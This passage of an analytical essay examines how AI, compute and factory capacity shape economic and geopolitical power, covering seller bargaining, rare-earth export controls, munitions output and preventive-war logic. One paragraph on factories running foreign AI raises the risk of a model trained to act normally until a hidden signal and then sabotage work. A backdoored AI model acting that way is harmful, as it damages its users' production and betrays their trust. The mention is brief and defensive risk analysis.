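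Sytsma's formula allows a fairer comparison. Leaving research aside, 1 per cent more physical capital raises output by 0.35 per cent. Adding 1 per cent more agents raises output by 0.065 per cent if agents do a tenth of the work, and by 0.585 per cent if they do nine-tenths. Extra compute therefore becomes more valuable as AI does more of the work, the reverse of what happens in Kording and Marinescu's model.

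Compute's advantage is even larger per dollar, because the stock of compute is small. Suppose a country's physical capital is worth three years of GDP, its compute is worth 3 per cent of one year's GDP, and agents do a tenth of the work. Another dollar of physical capital would then add about 12 cents of output a year, while another dollar of compute would add more than two dollars.

These calculations depend on the elasticity of 1 and the assumption that agents can do manual work, and the two camps disagree about both. Neither model includes trade between countries or can show who would receive the gains.

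### How a seller and a factory owner divide the gain

Suppose one country sells cognition and another owns the factories. The factory country has one unit of intelligence and one of physical production, so it produces 1.00. With frontier cognition from abroad (I = 100), it would produce 1.98, so it will pay at most 0.98 for that cognition.

Now suppose the factory country can download a free model that gives it I = 20. It can produce 1.905 without the seller, so the seller can charge at most about 0.075. The free model provides a fifth of the frontier model's intelligence but delivers 92 per cent of the gain.

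| Intelligence the factory country has without the seller | Most the seller can charge at elasticity 0.5 | Most the seller can charge at elasticity 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no free model) | 0.98 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 12.9 |
| 50 | 0.019 | 7.6 |

At an elasticity of 1.33, the factory country would produce 18.8 with frontier cognition, and the seller could take more than two-thirds of that output even if a fairly good free model existed. A factory owner's bargaining position therefore depends on free models and on how soon extra intelligence stops being useful.

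The example also assumes that the frontier model offers only more of the same intelligence. If it could make the factory 50% more productive in a way the free model couldn't, output would rise to 2.96 and the seller could charge up to 1.05. A lead of a few months could be worth a lot of money if those months include a discovery that factories need.

These are upper limits. As in the earlier example of German factories, competition between sellers would leave nearly all of the gain with the factory country. A single seller could charge close to the maximum, especially if it faced many factory owners who couldn't bargain effectively alone.

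A monopoly seller of AI still has to compete with human workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a monopolist whose AI can replace some workers. As long as firms use both AI and people for the same work, AI must cost the same per unit of work as people do, because firms would hire people instead if it cost more. A factory country with many inexpensive engineers can therefore more easily refuse a high price for AI than one with few.

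Factory owners may not keep the savings from AI. If cheap cognition lowers costs for every battery maker, competition will force them to pass much of the saving on to buyers, many of them abroad. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) similarly finds that cheaper compute can reduce the profits of firms that adapt another company's AI model to their own products, because it also changes the price they pay for AI and the prices they charge. Chinese manufacturers are especially likely to pass their gains on to buyers because their margins are thin and they have duplicated one another's investments.

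### Sellers who buy the factories

A company that can't charge much for its AI can try to buy the factories that use it. In the example with elasticity 0.5, a factory earns 1.00 a year without outside AI. If the AI company can buy it at a price based on those earnings, it keeps the whole gain of 0.98 a year. But an owner with a good free model can already earn 1.905 a year and will want a price based on that, which leaves the buyer a gain of only 0.075 a year. The purchase pays well only if the company buys before owners realise what cheap AI can do for them, or if it knows how to use AI in a factory and they don't.

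Jeff Bezos appears to be trying something like this. In March he was in talks to raise $100 billion for a fund that would buy manufacturers and equip them with AI, according to Bloomberg's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026). He also runs Prometheus, a start-up developing AI for engineering. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) describes a reported plan for the companies the fund buys to supply Prometheus with training data, because manufacturing data has no equivalent of the internet. Bezos declined to discuss the plan. If the plan is real, data is another reason to own factories, and free models do not weaken that reason.

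Bezos said in November that Prometheus' system can design a valve or an analogue chip in 12 hours, work that used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. The Chinese technology writer 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*, adds that Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin has tested the system on two projects. If competitors can't match it, a company with such a tool could buy a factory and make it more valuable than its present owner could.

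No company could buy control of world industry. Forethought estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or 4,000 times the proposed $100 billion fund. A company that started with $1 trillion of factories and had nine months before competitors caught up in AI would have to double its factories every month to overtake everyone else. A foreign buyer can take home only the profit, because the factory stays in the host country, where the government can tax it.

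### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

All these examples treat each country's factories as fixed. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, considers what happens when they multiply. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can invest its output in more workers, who produce more output. Davidson argues that growth could then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. He illustrates this with the formula

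Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Country A starts with twice country B's output, so A initially grows at 10 per cent a year while B grows at 5 per cent, and both rates rise as output grows. A is three times as large as B after five years and 11 times as large after nine. Under this formula A's output becomes infinite after ten years, so physical limits would have to slow its growth before then.

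Countries that trade freely can share the benefits of being large. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If the other three-quarters traded freely with each other, they would act as one economy three times as large and would grow faster than the United States. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest of the world.

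Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, but Davidson doubts that this would protect the others from a country that produced more than half of the world's output. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, that country would still produce more than half. With output doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate better terms.

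This argument assumes that all countries would lose the same share of their output, which is doubtful. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output. If losing foreign chips and machinery cut its output to a fifth of its former level, while the others kept half of theirs, its share would fall to 37.5 per cent and it would produce less than the others combined. The United States could well lose more than its rivals because its AI boom relies so heavily on imported equipment.

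A coalition would also have trouble staying together, because after it outgrew the rest of the world it could split, with the larger part outgrowing the smaller. Members might refuse to take part for fear of later being outgrown themselves. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear. A single country would not face this problem.

Davidson takes technological diffusion much more seriously. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. They can train models on the outputs of the leader's AI, take apart its robots and learn from what its companies announce. For example, OpenAI made systems like its o1 model easier to build by publishing a single graph about it. To stop this copying, the leader's government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make, which would reduce national income. Davidson therefore thinks a country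 could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a determined effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips.

Because of the same pressure to sell abroad, he forecasts that most manufacturing after AGI will take place outside the United States, even if America leads in AI. German factories, for example, would use American AI to make the first advanced robots in Germany, those robots would build the next ones nearby, and the industry would stay spread across the world. If Washington banned sales of AI to foreign factories, American companies would lose revenue and Chinese companies could take their customers.

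The weakest part of this forecast is the assumption that existing factories will still be useful after AGI. If new robots could build better factories on empty land within months, the location of the old ones would matter much less. But if the first doubling takes a year or more, as current estimates suggest, the countries that already have factories get a large head start.

### A small country with a large head start

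One reader of the essay replied that a large enough lead in AI would overcome diffusion, even for a small country such as Israel, because spies, engineers and imitators work at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. A product would be obsolete by the time others had taken it apart and learned to make it. Spying would also become harder, because no human would know the secrets.

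Davidson answered that imitators would have AI too, which should speed up copying about as much as invention. The reader replied that if progress were that fast, AI six months behind would be far too weak. Davidson found this plausible but doubted that physical capital would multiply quickly enough. He thought that once the burst of progress in AI software ended, other countries would soon have nearly equal AI, perhaps with years of industrial growth still ahead.

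The argument therefore depends on how quickly factories can double. If the small country starts with 5 per cent of the world's useful factories, and everyone else's stay constant during its six-month lead, it needs more than 19 times as many factories to end with over half the total. Its factories would have to double about every six weeks. If they double once a year, they grow by only 41 per cent in six months, and its share rises to about 7 per cent. The reader expected much faster growth than the one-year estimates, possibly through nanotechnology.

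Even then, the small country would need other governments to leave it alone while it imported huge quantities of minerals and machinery and its neighbours watched it prepare to overtake them. The reader's claim explicitly excludes war and a strong embargo, but those are the responses one would most expect, and a small country would be especially vulnerable to them.

### Countries with neither compute nor factories

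Most poor countries have few chips and few factories. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026, Coefficient Giving) models what happens if these countries adopt AI in production later than the leading economies. It counts China as a leading economy and covers the 5.4 billion people in other low- and middle-income countries.

In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a person. Machines cost more to use in poor countries because of expensive finance, tariffs, unreliable power and a shortage of engineers, and the workers they would replace earn less. A $100,000 robot that replaces one worker pays for itself in two and a half years if the worker earns $40,000 a year, but in 25 years if the worker earns $4,000.

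The delay is the time that falling machine costs take to cancel this disadvantage:

delay = halving time of machine costs × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years. Historical evidence gives a similar figure. The internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached slow-adopting countries six to eight years after fast-adopting ones, and Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries also use new technologies less intensively.

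In the central scenario, AI gradually raises growth in the leading economies from 2 to 18 per cent a year over 15 years, and poor countries get the same increase ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the poor countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. This compares two futures for the same countries, so it leaves out the existing gap between rich and poor countries. The table applies Latham-Proença's formula to other assumptions.

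| Eventual growth in leading economies | Income lost to a 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% a year (half of remaining human tasks automated) | 25% | 43% | 68% |
| 12.1% (three-quarters automated) | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 18% (all automated) | 55% | 80% | 96% |

The 18 per cent figure comes from another theoretical model, and Latham-Proença says the central result is "too fragile for a literal bet". The most extreme cases are also unlikely, because if machine costs fell fast enough to transform rich economies quickly, the delay would be shorter too. If costs halved every 18 months, the same tenfold disadvantage would cause only a five-year delay. But even that would be very expensive if growth came anywhere near these rates.

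Free cognition could help poor countries a great deal, at least at first. In the earlier production function, a country with 0.1 units of physical production and 0.1 of intelligence doubles its output from 0.1 to 0.2 when it gets a free model with I = 20. If it is short of expertise and starts with only 0.02 units of intelligence, its output rises sixfold, from 0.03 to 0.2. In both cases, output then stops growing until the country gets more machines.

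A lack of expertise may well be the larger problem for many poor countries. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) cites an estimate that productivity explains about two-thirds of the income differences between countries, with capital and working hours explaining the rest. But productivity here includes everything that makes the same workers and machines produce more, so it covers honest courts and reliable electricity as well as expertise. Someone can learn how to repair a pump from a model on a phone, but the model can't make the electricity supply reliable.

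Latham-Proença's model leaves out trade, which could help some poor countries and hurt others. A boom in robots and power grids would raise demand for Congolese cobalt and Chilean lithium, so a country with the right minerals could gain from factories it does not own. Countries that hoped to industrialise through cheap labour are more at risk. Poor countries have long exported clothes and other simple goods to pay for better machines, but this stops working if robots in richer countries can make those goods for less.

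## When production capacity gives a government leverage over others

The fourth premise in the case for physical production is that a government can use its factories as leverage over other governments. The trade conflict of 2025 and 2026 tested this fairly directly. China used its control of rare earths to make the United States back down on several measures. It could do so because rare earths combine features that few industrial products share.

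### What makes a threat to stop selling effective

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's trade policy in mind. He argued that trade strengthens a government in two ways. It supplies the country's economy and army with needed goods, which he called the supply effect. It also lets the government threaten to cut off trade that other countries benefit from, which he called the influence effect. This influence grows with the partner's gain from the trade and with how long and painful it would be for the partner to adjust to losing it. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's, so Germany could have severely damaged Bulgaria's economy by ending the trade, with little harm to its own.

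Hirschman later found a weakness in his own theory. In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, he argued that the weaker country usually cares far more about the relationship than the stronger one does, and so works harder to escape it.

His book mostly considers pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) study networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government also needs suitable laws and institutions at home. The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, the US government could make American companies hand over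 information, but it had no legal means to make them cut other countries off.

Together these theories imply five conditions for leverage. The table applies them to three products.

| Condition | Chinese rare-earth magnets | AI chips from the US and its partners | Chinese electric cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few other suppliers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slow to replace | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heavy loss to the buyer | Yes, within weeks | Yes, but over years | No |
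| Bearable loss to the seller | Yes | Partly | No, because many jobs depend on exports |
| A government able to direct the sellers | Yes | Yes at home, but it needs its allies | Yes |

China makes far more money from cars than from magnets, but a country cut off from Chinese cars can buy them elsewhere or keep its old ones longer. Most other manufactured goods can also be replaced or used for longer, so a large share of world production is weak evidence of leverage.

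Rare-earth magnets give China leverage partly because they are cheap. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that tripling the price of rare earths would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1 per cent, which implies that a $40,000 car contains about $20 of rare earths. Rare earths make up around 40 per cent of the cost of a magnet, so the car's magnets cost about $50. If China refuses to sell them, it loses $50 of revenue per car, while a carmaker with a 5 per cent margin loses $2,000 of profit on every car it can't finish and still has to pay its workers.

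The low price also limits how long the leverage can last. A carmaker that paid five times as much for magnets from somewhere else would add only $200 to the cost of the car, but almost nobody else makes them.

### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry, and magnets account for about 95 per cent of their use by value. Small amounts of the heavier ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, improve the magnets' performance. According to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, in 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the magnets.

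On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Officials issued the licences slowly. Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets plummet in May* (2025) reports that magnet exports in May were 70 per cent lower than a year earlier and worth less than $60 million. China's total exports that month exceeded $300 billion, so the lost sales cost it little. American buyers received just 46 tonnes of magnets in May, according to S&P Global. Fortune (2025) reported in early June that several production lines and plants in Europe had shut down and that Suzuki had stopped making some models.

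Washington retaliated in late May by stopping sales of chip-design software to China. It also restricted jet engines and ethane, according to CSIS's *London Calling*. After Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by phone on 5 June, negotiators met in London. The United States agreed to lift its new restrictions and China agreed to approve rare-earth exports, according to a CNN report published by KVIA. By July, China had regained access to most of what Washington had restricted, and magnet shipments to America were within 0.2 per cent of their 2024 monthly average.

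The second round went further. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China added five more rare earths to its controls. It also announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to trade parts made abroad if the parts contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is an upper limit, because Beijing is unlikely to refuse every licence.

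Trump and Xi reached a deal in South Korea at the end of October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side conceded. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended for a year both the extended blacklist and penalties aimed at Chinese shipping and shipbuilding. China suspended the October controls, dropped retaliatory tariffs and promised to buy American soybeans. It also promised general licences for American users, which the White House described as a de facto removal of controls dating back to 2023.

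Beijing still kept its April 2025 licensing rules in force for all seven rare-earth elements, according to Mining Technology. Between May 2025 and February 2026, China sent the United States 56 tonnes of rare-earth compounds and metals, down from 792 tonnes in the same months a year earlier, according to Silverado (2026), an American policy group. Some aerospace suppliers temporarily stopped production because of shortages of yttrium, which protects jet engines from heat.

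The April controls affected other buyers less. Sanderson (2026), writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that they hardly reduced China's total magnet exports for 2025, and that British companies mostly suffered delays. In November 2025 magnet shipments to Europe were 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11 per cent lower, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. A licensing system lets a government put pressure on one country while still selling to the rest, so it loses fewer sales and the other countries have less reason to join a common response.

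China next targeted Japan. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses, and in February it blacklisted 20 Japanese companies, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. CSIS interprets these steps as an attempt to deter Japan from supporting Taiwan.

The one-year suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. Trump and Xi made no progress on the mineral controls at their September summit, according to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*. In a call on 6 November, American officials pressed China to deliver the rare earths it had promised, AsiaOne reported in *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). Three days later, China extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, the day the wider trade deal expires, according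 to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of a separate set of restrictions on mineral exports to the United States, to 27 January. The harshest rules are therefore still suspended, while the April licences remain.

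### What China gained and how long it can last

So far China's leverage has worked mainly as a defense against American economic pressure. China got renewed sales of a less advanced chip, the postponement of new American restrictions, and a tariff cut that the White House officially tied to Chinese action on fentanyl. It did not get Washington to drop its main controls on advanced chips. CSIS concludes that China's rare-earth controls have repeatedly restrained the United States from using its own economic weapons.

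CSIS also argues that the controls backfired, because they led other countries to build supply chains that bypass China. The US government has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare-earth projects. It has bought a large stake in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas became the first outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide, at its plant in Malaysia.

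The IEA estimates that existing producers outside China, even with their planned expansions, could meet well under a fifth of magnet demand outside China in 2035. Closing the gap would cost about $60 billion over ten years. That is small compared with the value of the production at risk, but no single carmaker has much reason to pay for a magnet industry that its competitors could also use.

The record of past efforts to reduce dependence on China is also discouraging. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan financed new mines and eventually cut its demand for rare earths by 30 per cent. Yet China's share of magnet production rose from around half in 2005 to 94 per cent by 2024. New producers struggle to survive once the crisis passes and Chinese supply drives prices down again, so the American price guarantee matters more than the size of the subsidies. Hirschman's point about attention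 applies here, because buyers must keep paying for alternatives in years when nothing goes wrong.

A stockpile would help sooner. The IEA puts the net cost of holding a year's supply for all countries outside China at around $200 million. A stockpile that size would give governments a year to negotiate instead of a few weeks, though it would not replace a magnet industry.

Cheap machine cognition could end this chokepoint sooner. The IEA says new producers lack, among other things, data on how to separate the metals and practical knowledge of how to make magnets to industrial specifications. AI might help with both, and it might also find good magnets that need no heavy rare earths. Machinery is a harder problem. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for one important step in making strong magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

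### American chip controls by the same conditions

Advanced chips meet the first two conditions as well as magnets do. Few companies can make them, and Chinese production will stay far behind for years. But a cut-off hurts much more slowly. A car factory uses up its magnets within weeks, while a data centre that can't buy new chips can keep running its old ones. The export controls left China with a widening gap in compute, but they did not force Beijing to decide anything by a certain date.

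Since 2022 Washington has used the controls mainly to slow Chinese AI, a strategy of denial that can work well without changing Chinese policy. To use the same controls as leverage, the United States has to be willing to relax them, which lets China get some of the chips. Washington made such a trade in July 2025, when it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that this was part of the trade deal on magnets. Washington later allowed some chip sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. Every chip sold this way weakens the attempt to slow Chinese AI. Chip-design software was easier to bargain with, because Washington had restricted it only weeks before it agreed to lift the restriction.

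The United States also bears more of the cost. When it first restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion. China can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, but Washington would struggle to answer a further cut in magnet exports with a chip ban already in place.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan also hold much of the leverage. Japan makes roughly 90 per cent of two essential groups of chip materials, according to CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*. The United States can restrict some companies in these countries through its rules on foreign products made with American technology, but it still depends on their governments to cooperate.

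None of those three economies has industry on China's scale, and poorer countries control chokepoints too. According to the IEA, export restrictions by the Democratic Republic of the Congo were the main reason cobalt prices rose by about 130 per cent. In early 2026 Iran tried to block the Strait of Hormuz, which raised the price of oil, gas and shipping and disrupted supplies of Qatari helium for chip plants. Iran relied on force and geography, and had neither advanced AI nor a large manufacturing sector.

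### Shells, drones and ships

The volume of production matters directly for military strength, whether or not other countries depend on the products, as the war in Ukraine has shown. Russia was making about 250,000 artillery shells a month, or three million a year, according to NATO estimates that CNN reported in March 2024. The United States and Europe together could make about 1.2 million a year for Ukraine.

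Russia has less than 2 per cent of world manufacturing, while the United States and the EU together have a third, but Russia had kept its old ammunition plants and put them on a war footing. American factories were making around 14,000 shells a month before the invasion of Ukraine and took until about 2025 to reach 40,000. In the first years of a war, a country's weapons plants and stockpiles matter more than its total industry. The rest of its industry matters later, if the war lasts long enough to convert it to weapons production.

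Drones are quicker to assemble. Ukraine has little heavy industry left, but it expects to make millions of small attack drones this year, largely because its workshops have been able to buy motors, batteries and electronics from China. A country that controls the supply of those parts can limit how many drones others make. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then lost its only battery supplier. The company had to ration batteries to one per drone and expected no new supplier until the following spring.

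A count of drones also doesn't show how many reach their targets. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to do so. Suppose one side makes a million drones and its rival makes three million, and 30 per cent of each side's drones get through, or 300,000 and 900,000. If better software doubles the smaller side's success rate, 600,000 of its drones get through, the same as if it had doubled production, but it is still behind. If the rival copies the software, the ratio returns to three to one. A lead in cognition can therefore make up for a moderate disadvantage in production, but only until the rival catches up.

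Quality may make up for numbers even less well in other kinds of fighting. The engineer Frederick Lanchester showed in 1916 that if every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A force a third the size of its enemy would then need units nine times as effective to match it. Real battles rarely follow this formula closely, because terrain, surprise and supply also matter.

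The gap is widest in shipbuilding. In 2024 China built more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage and the United States about 0.1 per cent. A US Navy briefing slide from 2023 put the capacity of Chinese shipyards at 232 times that of American ones. That figure is a poor measure of the present balance at sea, because it mostly reflects cargo ships and tankers, which need none of the radars and missiles that make warships slow to build. The Chinese navy has more ships, but in 2024 the American fleet had more than twice as many missile launch tubes. South Korea and Japan, both American allies, build most of the merchant ships that China does not. China's yards would matter most in a long war, in which each side had to repair damaged ships and replace lost ones.

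A government can also gain leverage by controlling the supply of a component that another country's weapons need. CSIS reports that the United States is trying to replace munitions it used in the conflict with Iran, and that American missiles need rare-earth magnets. From January 2027 the Pentagon will bar its suppliers from using Chinese magnets, but CSIS doubts that the suppliers can comply unless far more production starts outside China. In a war over Taiwan, China would probably stop selling magnets to American weapons makers just as they needed to increase production.

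### Measuring power by steel and energy

Political scientists have long tried to reduce national power to a number. The most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, which J. David Singer and his colleagues developed for the Correlates of War project. It averages a country's share of the world total in six things:

index = (population + urban population + iron and steel + energy use + military spending + military personnel) / 6

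China makes over half of the world's steel and the United States about 4 per cent, so steel alone puts China about eight percentage points ahead in the index. China overtook the United States on the index in the 1990s, when hardly anyone thought it was the stronger country. The index does not measure technology, and it counts a tonne of steel in an empty apartment block the same as a tonne in a warship.

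In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that all such totals count a country's resources without subtracting what it has to spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. In the nineteenth century China had a far larger population than Britain and probably a larger economy, but it lost both Opium Wars because it had little left over to fight with. Beckley instead multiplied total GDP by GDP per person, which gives more weight to rich countries. He found that this measure predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than the older index did.

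By Beckley's measure, the United States was about ten times as powerful as China in 2024 at market exchange rates, but only about two and a half times as powerful after adjustment for lower Chinese prices. The adjustment makes sense for soldiers and shells, which cost less in China, but not for imported chips. Because the result changes fourfold with the choice of exchange rate, the measure can't settle the dispute. Beckley is still right that China's share of world manufacturing overstates how much its government could devote to a conflict.

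Automation could weaken that objection. Much of what Beckley subtracts is the cost of supporting people, whereas a robot needs only electricity, repairs and eventually a replacement. If robots did most of the work, more of a country's gross output would be available to its government, and steel and energy would become better measures of power.

### Power that needs few factories

Hacking is the clearest case of cognition giving power without production. In August 2025 a cyberattack stopped work at Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, for about five weeks and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit earlier that year, according to the FBI. Both attacks came before AI models could find and exploit software flaws as well as they can now. A country with the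 best models and enough compute could search a rival's power grid, ports and factories for flaws on a scale human hackers could not match.

The ability to hack a rival is awkward to use as leverage. If a government threatens to exploit a particular flaw, its rival learns where to look and can fix it. Companies usually restore hacked systems within weeks, while a factory destroyed by a missile takes years to rebuild. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems as it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which disrupted communications but did not win the war. Hacking is probably most valuable in the first days of a conflict, or for stealing secrets over a long period.

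A discovery in mathematics may be worth even more. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the American government first and are keeping the methods secret. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies and the agency see no immediate danger to the public, and the Financial Times reported that RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, remains unbroken.

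A government could not have gained this knowledge by producing more steel or electricity. If an intelligence agency had made the discovery and kept it secret, it might have read messages that other governments believed were safe. In Farrell and Newman's terms, that would be a panopticon effect without control of any hub. Because this access would work best in secret, it would give a government information more than a means of coercion.

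The advantage may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could well do so within months. Users can switch to the newer American encryption standards, which are not affected. But switching won't protect messages a rival has already recorded. Some equipment in factories and power stations is also too old to accept new software, so someone will have to replace it by hand.

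These cases are a serious problem for the claim that power follows production. A country could learn a rival's plans or stop the rival's factories at a critical moment, though it would not gain ships or magnets by doing so. This requires better AI than the rival has, and cheap models available to everyone do not provide that advantage.

### Factories that run on foreign AI

A country that makes most of the world's machines could still depend on others for the AI that runs them. In *Agent Manufacturing* (2026), Yilei Zhang, an engineer at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, argues that AI agents will take over the planning, scheduling and problem-solving that engineers and managers do in factories. Zhang concludes that countries will compete less over manufacturing capacity and more over the models and software that coordinate it. This is mostly a forecast. A survey that Zhang cites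 found evidence related to deployment for only 9.1 per cent of industrial agent systems.

Cases involving older software already show how such dependence works. In 2025, an American restriction on chip-design tools affected Chinese companies that had their own engineers and factories. That July, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned oil refiner in India, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

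An AI seller's leverage over a factory country depends heavily on whether that country has a substitute ready. In the earlier example of a factory country that buys frontier AI from abroad, losing that AI would cut output by about half if the country had only its own engineers to replace it, but by only 4 per cent if it could switch to a good free model. The seller therefore has very little leverage over a customer that has tested an open-weight model and owns the chips to run it.

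Few countries have prepared for this. American models received 93 per cent of visits to major AI chatbot sites in August 2025, according to a RAND study cited by CFR. Website visits are a poor measure of what factories use, but they suggest how many people would have to switch suppliers. France announced in early 2026 that it would phase out some Microsoft products and other American platforms in government, partly to reduce such dependence.

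A downloaded model removes the risk of a sudden cut-off but leaves others. Its developer could have trained it to behave normally until it receives a particular signal and then to make mistakes, and nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to rule this out. This risk applies equally to a German factory using a Chinese model and a Chinese factory using an American one. With a closed model, the supplier may also see the factory's designs, output and faults, which a rival government would want to know. A manufacturer can reduce these risks by keeping engineers who can check the AI's work and run the plant without it, but doing so gives up part of the saving that made the AI attractive.

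## What a shift towards production would do to the stability of an AI race

A government that expects to become weaker has a reason to attack now, and political scientists call such an attack preventive. If governments come to believe that factories will decide future power more than AI models will, a different government will have this reason. On balance, this belief would probably make war less likely, because reaching advanced AI first would matter less. The main new danger would come from a country that leads in AI, trails in industry and thinks its power has peaked.

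### Why an expected decline can cause war

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that know each other's strength should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to, and one of his answers is the commitment problem. No court or police force can make a government keep a promise once it is strong enough to break it. A government that is growing stronger may sincerely offer to be generous in future, but it can't bind itself not to use its strength then.

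Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this causes war when power shifts far enough and fast enough. A version with two periods illustrates the logic. Suppose two governments divide something worth 1 in each period. The declining side would win all of it in a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ later. War costs each side c per period, and the declining side gives the later period a weight of d compared with the present. If it fights now, it can expect

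(p₁ − c)(1 + d)

If it keeps the peace, the most it can get now is the whole prize, 1. Later, the rising side will offer only what the declining side could get by fighting at that point, p₂ − c. The declining side therefore fights if

(p₁ − c)(1 + d) > 1 + d(p₂ − c)

With p₁ = 0.8, c = 0.1 and d = 1, fighting is worth 1.4 to the declining side and peace is worth 0.9 + p₂. It therefore fights if it expects p₂, its later chance of winning, to be below 0.5.

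The rising side could promise to be more generous, but it will never accept less than it could win by fighting. The most it can credibly promise the declining side is therefore p₂ + c, which includes everything that peace saves. Powell uses this more demanding test, under which war is unavoidable in the example only if p₂ is below 0.3. If p₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5, peace depends on how the two sides would later share the savings.

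| Cost of war to each side (c) | Weight on the later period (d) | Fights if p₂ is below this, when the rising side keeps the savings | Fights if p₂ is below this, when the declining side gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 1 | never | never |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A weight of 5 could mean that the later period lasts five times as long as the earlier one. A government that believes an AI lead would be permanent puts a very high weight, d, on the later period, so even a small expected decline could make it fight. A higher cost of war, c, makes fighting less attractive. If c is greater than 0.8, as it surely would be in a nuclear war, fighting has a negative payoff and the declining side keeps the peace.

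The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. In Powell's longer version, patient governments bargain over many rounds. If war destroys a tenth of what they are fighting over, the declining side attacks only if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than 11 percentage points from one round to the next. A drop of 40 points in one round would cause a war, but ten drops of four points would not, because the two sides could adjust their settlement a little each time.

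### Which government would be in decline

Which country fears decline depends on what each government believes will decide future power. If it is the lead in AI, China is the declining side, because it is behind and has the most to lose from American progress. The United States is the declining side if production matters more, because it has the better models today but would later face a larger Chinese industry.

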